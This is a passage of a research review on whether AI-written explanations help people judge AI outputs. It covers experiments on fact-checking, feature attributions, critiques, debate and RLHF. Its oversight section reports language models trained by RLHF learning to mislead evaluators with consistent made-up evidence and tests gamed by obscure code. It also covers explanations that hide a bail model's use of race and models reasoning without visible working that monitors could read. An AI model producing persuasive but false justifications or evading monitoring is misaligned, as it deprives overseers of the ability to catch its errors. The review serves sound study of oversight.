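While they had the AI's help, people shown incorrect explanations were less accurate than people shown correct ones (p = 0.02). The AI's answers were always right, so the people shown incorrect explanations must have rejected more of them. This is the risk that Fok and Weld see when a good answer comes with bad reasoning.

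The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. After the AI help stopped, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The group that had seen incorrect explanations scored only two points lower than people who had seen no explanations. It had improved by 11 points since the first six buildings, compared with about 14 in the other two groups with AI help.

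The descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). They may have learned to recognise the buildings from the correct labels while getting the wrong idea of what distinguishes the styles. That would matter most to a student who has to explain an answer, or to a professional who later sees a building or patient unlike the earlier ones.

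Misleading explanations don't always persuade people. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) report that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles, even though the AI's advice was accurate. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations for predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also warns that unfaithful or overcomplicated explanations may lead people to reject good advice.

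### How accurate an explanation has to be

These experiments used explanations that were either correct or incorrect, but real feature attributions are usually partly correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested several degrees of correctness. The 200 participants saw charts of a wavy line, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A chart belonged to class A if one short stretch of the line contained an added peak and to class B if it contained an added valley. The stretch could be anywhere, and the rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so people needed the explanation, a highlighted band, to find it. For one group, the band covered the whole stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the stretch.

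Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. They could still see the band, but it showed only where to look, so it didn't reveal the AI's answer.

| How much of the stretch the band covered | Predictions that were right | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
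| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Many of the 51 people with a perfectly placed band did little better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent. Another 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. With 70 or 55 per cent coverage, nobody correctly predicted more than 15. Yet 37 per cent of the people with the least accurate bands agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those with the most accurate bands.

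The researchers interpret the results as a threshold, between 70 and 100 per cent, below which further errors make no difference. A steady decline fits the data just as well. People's accuracy fell by 6.6 points at the first step and 8.1 at the second, although only the second fall was statistically significant. It then stopped falling, but by then it was already close to chance and could not fall much further.

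The experiment shows that large errors in an explanation can prevent people from understanding a model, at least when they have no other information. Because the researchers set the explanations' accuracy themselves instead of estimating it, the experiment doesn't show that the scores computed for real explanations measure anything useful to people. The two usual ways to score a real explanation can also give conflicting results for the same explanation. One is the deletion test described earlier, and the other measures how much the highlights overlap with a region known to matter.

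*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reviews three studies that compared such scores with how people performed, including the husky and wolf experiment described earlier and the 2021 experiment with ImageNet photographs and dogs. None found that explanations with better scores were clearly more helpful. The explanations also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden a real link. So far, though, a higher computed score is not good evidence that people will understand the model better.

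### Concealing race and gender in a bail model

An explanation can even get a nearly perfect score while hiding the most important fact about a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, demonstrated this with American bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

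The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but neither of the two facts the students wanted. It was a set of if-then rules, so they could show it directly to some participants. They also generated three explanations, each a simpler-looking summary of the model in the form of other if-then rules. They measured the quality of a summary E of a model B by its fidelity:

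fidelity = P(E(x) = B(x))

A summary's fidelity is the share of defendants for whom it gives the same answer as the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail record and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
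| Summary with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail record and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences are too large for chance to explain. The reasons the students wrote down were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the summaries. The researchers had warned everyone that the summaries showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently did not help much.

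The summaries could conceal the model's use of race because other facts about a defendant can act as proxies for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a summary can mislead even with perfect fidelity. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model classifies a defendant as risky whenever x₂ is at least zero, and the summary does so whenever x₁ is at least zero. The two match for every defendant, so fidelity is 100 per cent, but the summary names an input that the model never uses. If x₂ were a person's race and x₁ a postcode that matched it exactly, the summary would not reveal that the model used race. An auditor could detect the difference only by changing one input while holding the other constant.

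Rules that never mention race can still treat racial groups differently. If they reproduce 98 per cent of a model's decisions, they must treat the groups almost as differently as the model does. Comparing the model's decisions by race would show any such difference, whether or not the explanation was misleading.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a remedy along these lines with six other students, who could ask for summaries of different aspects of the model's behavior, such as how it treated defendants of each race. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well the remedy works, and it depends on the user thinking to ask about the right fact.

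### Whether faithfulness matters for a single decision

Fok and Weld claim that an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer, but this applies only to "a single isolated decision". They point out that a faithful explanation can be useless for checking the answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model describes exactly how it reached its answer, but nobody could use the list to check whether that answer is right. The 2021 ImageNet experiment supports their claim, since decoy heatmaps with no connection to the classifier helped people about as much as real ones. In the bird experiment, too, experts were swayed by whether the photographs fitted the label.

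The claim is most convincing for tasks where people can check an answer directly, such as finding a path through a maze. But Fok and Weld themselves argue that most tasks don't allow this. In those tasks, an explanation can usually only expose a bad reason, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a spot outside the lung. If an unfaithful explanation highlighted a plausible spot inside the lung instead, the doctor would lose the only warning. The loss may be small in practice, because the experiments on single decisions found that people seldom benefited from such warnings, but that would still be a poor reason to accept unfaithful explanations in medicine.

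Most professionals who use a model make many decisions with it. A doctor who reads its explanations every day will form a view of when to trust the model, and unfaithful explanations would make that view wrong. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI is capable of. They also suggest that explanations may be better suited to debugging, auditing and discovering new knowledge than to individual decisions.

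An explanation used for an audit must be faithful to the model, because the auditor wants to know what the model used. The law students who saw a summary that left out race could not tell from it that they were approving a model they would have rejected. A true statement about bail risk would not have helped them if the model had not used that information.

People who want to learn about the task from a model need an explanation that is both faithful to the model and true of the world. If the model has found a real pattern, such as the frequent use of "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews, they may learn a different, untested pattern from an unfaithful explanation. If the model has learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background, an engineer can use a faithful explanation to see what to fix, but a zoology student would learn something false from it.

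## Explanations written by language models

Bansal and colleagues had to write their law-school rationales by hand in 2021, but language models now explain most of their answers fluently without being asked. These written explanations differ from heatmaps and highlighted words in three ways.

A language model can defend almost any answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues obtained explanations for wrong answers to 12 factual questions by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct. Such arguments can sway people even on questions they can judge well on their own. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of 200 answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people also read a model's argument for the answer, against it, or both. Training may add to the effect, because companies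 train models partly on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

Second, the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but even this may not support the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems paired with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The models may have done useful computation that the text did not show, and the experiments did not test whether the written reasoning reflected how the models reached their answers.

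Users often assume that a language model's explanations describe how it reached its answers. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine treated its explanations as at least somewhat faithful in this sense. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea, and one of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

Third, a language model can cite documents that the user has not seen. For example, it can link to a table that answers a question about Brazil's population.

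### Reading an explanation or the evidence

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared a model's explanation with the evidence behind it. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool readers. Software retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) used them to judge whether the claim was true and explain why in a short paragraph. It judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly.

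People judged 59 per cent of the claims correctly without help, 73 per cent with the passages and 74 per cent with the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The explanation therefore seemed better overall, but the results differed depending on whether ChatGPT was right about the claim.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
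|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. On these averages, explanations help more than passages only if the model is right about more than 70 per cent of claims. Newer models are more accurate, which favours explanations on average but doesn't help people when the model is wrong.

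People who saw both the passages and the explanation took as long as people who saw only the passages. Their accuracy was 8 points higher when ChatGPT was right and 11 points lower when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed real effects of that size.

The passages are also only a partly independent check, because some of ChatGPT's mistakes came from gaps in them that readers could not fill either. ChatGPT was right about 80 per cent of the claims when the passages contained all the necessary evidence and 68 per cent when they did not. People who read the passages were also less accurate when evidence was missing.

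### The case for and against

To try to make people more critical, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, and showed people both without a verdict (last row of the table). They liken this to a single round of debate, a proposed method for supervising AI.

People who saw both arguments did much better than people who saw one explanation when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, and much worse when it was right. The second argument apparently made people less likely to side with ChatGPT but no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A measure of that ability, d′, is about 0.75 for both groups when calculated from the averages. People would be more accurate with a single explanation than with both arguments whenever ChatGPT is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

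The false argument was often as convincing as the true one. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT ranked him third in its supporting paragraph and fifth in its opposing one. A reader without the records could not tell which was right. In about 42 per cent of cases, people said they had chosen the stronger argument. In another 27 per cent, both paragraphs supported the same answer because ChatGPT had not argued for the other side as instructed. That failure was a useful clue, but a more capable model might not make the same mistake.

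*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested two-sided arguments on problems that participants could not check. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of which were wrong. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the published accuracy.

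| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the full trace were just as accurate. The full-trace group accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers, with a much larger increase for the right ones. With 25 people and about 200 judgements per group, chance could explain all the differences in accuracy.

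In both experiments, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw two-sided arguments. Neither experiment gives good evidence that the arguments improved people's judgement, and in the first, the arguments led people to make wrong decisions in many cases they would otherwise have got right.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources would help people more than explanations. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with two possible answers, with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and Theta was wrong on half of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither.

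| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources without an explanation led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People accepted more wrong answers than right ones even without an explanation, because the questions were chosen to be misleading.

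If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 63 per cent with answers alone, 69 with sources, 72 with explanations and 74 with both. People would catch the most errors with sources alone, but they would also reject right answers more often.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, people wanted to ask one 65 per cent of the time if it gave only an answer, and 28 per cent of the time if it also gave an explanation.

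As mentioned earlier, people in this experiment rarely clicked on links, so it is less clear how the sources helped. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link answered correctly only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but didn't open them. This difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

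Some participants took the links as a sign of quality without reading them. Twenty-nine said they had given a different answer from Theta's when it cited no sources, although the researchers had assigned the links regardless of whether the answer was right. If the links were invented or irrelevant, this habit could increase overreliance. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found popular AI search tools often made statements their sources did not support.

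Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so these three questions may have been easier in other ways.

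A reader can notice a contradiction without outside knowledge or a link. In the fact-checking experiment with ChatGPT, too, contradiction was the most common reason (41 per cent of cases) when people who saw only an explanation correctly rejected its wrong verdict. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. But this helps only when the model contradicts itself, and people still accepted about seven in ten of Theta's self-contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

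### Evidence on the same page

People used evidence far more when it was easier to reach. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking task, the evidence opened on the same page. Of the 208 participants, 64 per cent opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three never opened any.

One group saw only the AI's verdict and how certain it was. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the uncertainty. The uncertainty explanations quoted passages that agreed or conflicted, with a note on whether each made the AI more or less certain. The researchers expected these explanations to make people more cautious.

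| What people saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Also an explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Also an explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People's use of the verdicts differed in the expected direction, but not significantly. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the gap between the two kinds of explanation is less than a third of a verdict per person. Some people found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. The only clear difference in the table is in how many people opened every document.

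Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. But every group had the documents, so the study could not test whether seeing them made the difference. The task also made caution easy because people, unlike Theta's users, did not have to commit to an answer.

### More reliance or confidence, but the same accuracy

Without outside evidence, a well-written explanation may change little except how readily people agree with the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters also read an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in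 a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only the prediction. The most persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. An unplanned analysis suggests why following the AI more often did not raise accuracy, even though most of its predictions were right. People also followed more of the wrong predictions, and in some groups this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones.

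Participants learned the correct answer after each of the 20 cases, but this feedback, which Berger and colleagues consider very important, was not enough to make the explanations useful.

The before-and-after experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues, also measured confidence. Its 27 participants, all students, had to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of another model's decision.

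| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose with the answer and confidence rose with the explanation. The rise in confidence was small but significant (p = 0.01).

In a second study, 100 other students worked on similar puzzles, with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Accuracy was 24.6 per cent without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with it. It was not significantly higher with heatmaps, a list of probabilities for each option or Claude's explanations than with the AI's answer alone. People who read Claude's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities. The differences between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and the explanations and probabilities accompanied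 answers from different models.

### An exception on logic questions

The third study found the opposite. Eighty students answered ten law-school logic questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of the ten.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Mistakes corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Also probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
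| Also an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Also ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were 24 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its answers, and more accurate than the model alone. The 24-point gain over answers alone is one of the largest in the experiments described here. On average, people who read the explanations accepted 1.6 more of the model's six right answers and corrected 0.8 more of its four mistakes.

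The gain in accuracy is significant, but the gain in corrected mistakes is less certain. The paper reports identical test statistics for both, which is probably a copying error. Each group had only 20 people, and they all judged the same four mistakes.

The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so the law-school task did not make every explanation helpful. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been easier to check because a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question. To check a paragraph about a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes. The explanations may also have differed in quality, since Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes in a puzzle and the researchers had to give it the number. Cohen and colleagues list both possibilities and say their studies can't separate them, because the task, the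 model and the explanations all changed at once.

### Finding the faulty step

The way an explanation lays out its reasoning steps may affect how well people can check them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six ways of showing GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They planted exactly one error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some explanations and asked 50 people to point to the faulty step or say there was none. Reporting an error in sound reasoning is a false alarm.

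| Way of showing the reasoning | Faulty step found | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, with the share that agreed | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
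| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, which began with a plan, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain steps gave the best results on both measures. A plan gives readers more text to compare with what follows, and it may make faulty reasoning look well organised.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match their performance, but this is only partly true. Participants most often named plain steps as the best format for noticing errors, which it was. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and it came a close second, though it produced the most false alarms.

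These percentages are based on at most 50 judgements per format, divided between sound and faulty reasoning, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 19.2 per cent are consistent with two and five cases out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 per cent for finding the faulty step is much less likely to be due to chance.

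The researchers also spread the errors unevenly. On the factual problems, they planted errors only in the series of smaller problems and the template format, so the scores for those two formats partly reflect a different task. This doesn't affect the comparison between plain steps and the plan, since neither contained errors on the factual problems.

The researchers recruited participants through announcements in university classes and showed them the same problem in all six formats, in random order. Someone who had read a correct version could use it to find the mistake in a faulty one. Randomizing the order spread this advantage across the formats, but the advantage probably made errors easier to find than they would be for a user who sees a single explanation. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own errors, because they sat in one step of otherwise correct reasoning.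 When a model misreads a question, every later step can follow logically from the mistake.

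## What the results imply for people who oversee AI systems

Most people in the experiments described so far used an AI's answer to make a decision of their own. Someone who oversees an AI system decides whether its output is good enough to use, to reward in training or to let through, and the system may know more about the task than the overseer does. Three premises and a conclusion connect the experiments to this job:

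1. Overseers judge outputs with help from explanations that AI systems produce.
2. In experiments, such explanations have often led people to accept more wrong answers.
3. Oversight depends on catching wrong answers, which may be rare and costly to miss.
4. Developers therefore can't assume that explanations improve oversight.

The conclusion is modest. Explanations could still help a particular overseer with a particular task, but whoever adds them needs evidence that they do.

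### Do the premises hold?

Overseers already read a lot of AI-written explanation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. For AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have another AI review the agent's actions and written reasoning. This monitoring can trigger a review by a person, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). Overseers may have less written reasoning to review in future. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including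 ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

The second premise allows for exceptions, and overseers differ from the people in those experiments. Most of those people were crowd workers who spent a minute or two on each case, while an overseer may be a trained expert with an hour and the tools to run a program or search for evidence. But an overseer may also know little that the model doesn't, whereas a crowd worker judging a beer review knows about as much as the model. The overseen model's training may also have made its explanations more persuasive.

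The third premise matters because accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors, as in the earlier signal-detection example, and this is harder to notice when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong. Without an explanation, a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the right outputs and catches 50 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the reviewer accepts 98 per cent of the right outputs but catches only 25 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer's accuracy rises from 89.6 to 97.3 per cent, with about 79 fewer needless rejections and 2.5 more missed errors. The explanation therefore does more harm than good if a missed error is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless rejection. That could easily be true of a command that deletes a hospital's records, but not of a film recommendation.

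### Training a model to win approval

RLHF rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model's errors harder to catch. People judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, without being told which version produced them.

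In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote.

| Task and source of the training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
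|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more correct, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The programmers who evaluated the models' programs spent slightly longer on those written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators weren't getting lazy.

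Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, which revealed its mistakes. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The training therefore weakened a clue, self-contradiction, that had helped people catch ChatGPT's errors in fact-checking.

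The models were small, and the time limits were tight. For the programs, the training rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how their evaluators checked code, and used no human ratings. But the same models misled people far less when rewarded for being correct, so the problem seems to lie in what the training rewarded. The result also makes experiments with older explanations less reassuring, because LIME's highlights may mislead people by accident, but nobody has trained LIME on which highlights people find convincing.

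### Critiques

An overseer can also ask an AI what is wrong with an output, which might work better than asking it to defend the output. For example, if a seating plan has to satisfy 40 conditions, an overseer has to check all 40 to confirm it. But if the AI says the plan puts two rivals side by side, the overseer only has to look at those two seats, and can reject the plan if the objection is right. A persuasive defence could leave out the condition that the plan breaks.

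Overseers can therefore verify a critique that points to a specific flaw, which they can't do with most explanations. If the objection is wrong, though, the plan may still break another condition. People may also reject sound work if they accept objections without checking them.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list as many faults as they could find in summaries of longer texts. Some people worked unaided, and others saw eight critiques written by a language model. In one of the paper's examples, a summary describes a story about a king as set in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the setting is actually a video game, which a reader can confirm from the king's name, "Minecraft Steve".

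Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to make hard to detect. People found it 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 per cent of the time without. With the critiques, they also listed more valid faults per summary, 0.96 compared with 0.62. The share of their objections that were valid was about the same, at 71 per cent with critiques and 73 per cent without, so the number of invalid objections also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

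Both groups saw the same kinds of summary, so the difference came from the critiques. But people were told to look for faults, which may have made them more critical than someone who only has to approve or reject. The experiment also didn't measure how often critiques would make people reject a sound summary. Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can sometimes detect a poor answer but fail to identify what is wrong with it, so the lack of a good critique is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

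### Experienced programmers and a trained critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were closer to real overseers. OpenAI paid them to rate ChatGPT's outputs for training, and they had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing a piece of ChatGPT's code. Some reviewed it alone, and others started from a draft review by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors.

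CriticGPT working alone caught substantially more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors working alone did. Contractors who used it wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who didn't. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. CriticGPT's help still made the contractors' reviews somewhat less accurate, since contractors working alone raised the fewest false alarms.

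The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, they asked people to look again with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6 per cent received a similarly poor rating. The difference may reflect both CriticGPT's selection of answers to recheck and its critiques, and the selection may have helped more.

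About three quarters of CriticGPT's warnings did not lead to a much lower rating, and that share would grow if errors were rarer. If a share e of outputs is wrong, and a critic objects to a share H of the wrong ones and F of the right ones, then

P(output is wrong, given an objection) = eH / [eH + (1 − e)F]

For instance, if a critic objected to 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 16 per cent of right ones, and 6 per cent of outputs were wrong, 24 per cent of its objections would be justified. If only one output in 1,000 were wrong, that share would fall to 0.5 per cent. An overseer would then have to read about 200 objections to find one real error, and might stop reading them carefully long before that.

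### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case, so the judge should get critiques as well as defences. The approach depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of earlier debate experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text they could not read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate when the advisers had access to a text hidden from the judge.

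Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that when judges in Khan's experiments had only one adviser, they agreed with it more often if it was stronger, and were less accurate as a result. Persuasive skill apparently does less harm when someone equally skilled argues the other side.

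Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 per cent. Someone who always accepts a good model's own answer may score 90 per cent, so debate could outperform consultancy and still be less accurate than this.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. People with no special expertise chose between two statements about a technology, for example whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

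The researchers describe this as a substantial improvement, but people in the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the debates had only made them unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily explain the final nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser. The result is encouraging for people with false beliefs about a subject, but accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still too low to rely on for oversight.

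A language model could also replace the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but did not help most of the other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games between AI systems. Of the four, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger.

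### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Overseers can also question a model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People using the model would then do better than either alone without detecting any flaw in its reasoning, and their advantage would shrink as models answered more questions correctly. People may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would explain the lower accuracy in longer conversations even if the conversations helped.

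In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that few participants would know the answer to. Each of 192 people answered four questions alone, then answered them again after questioning a model. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

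People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after talking with the model, significantly below the model's 75 per cent. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong (37.5 per cent). In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so the person had no error to catch. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or both.

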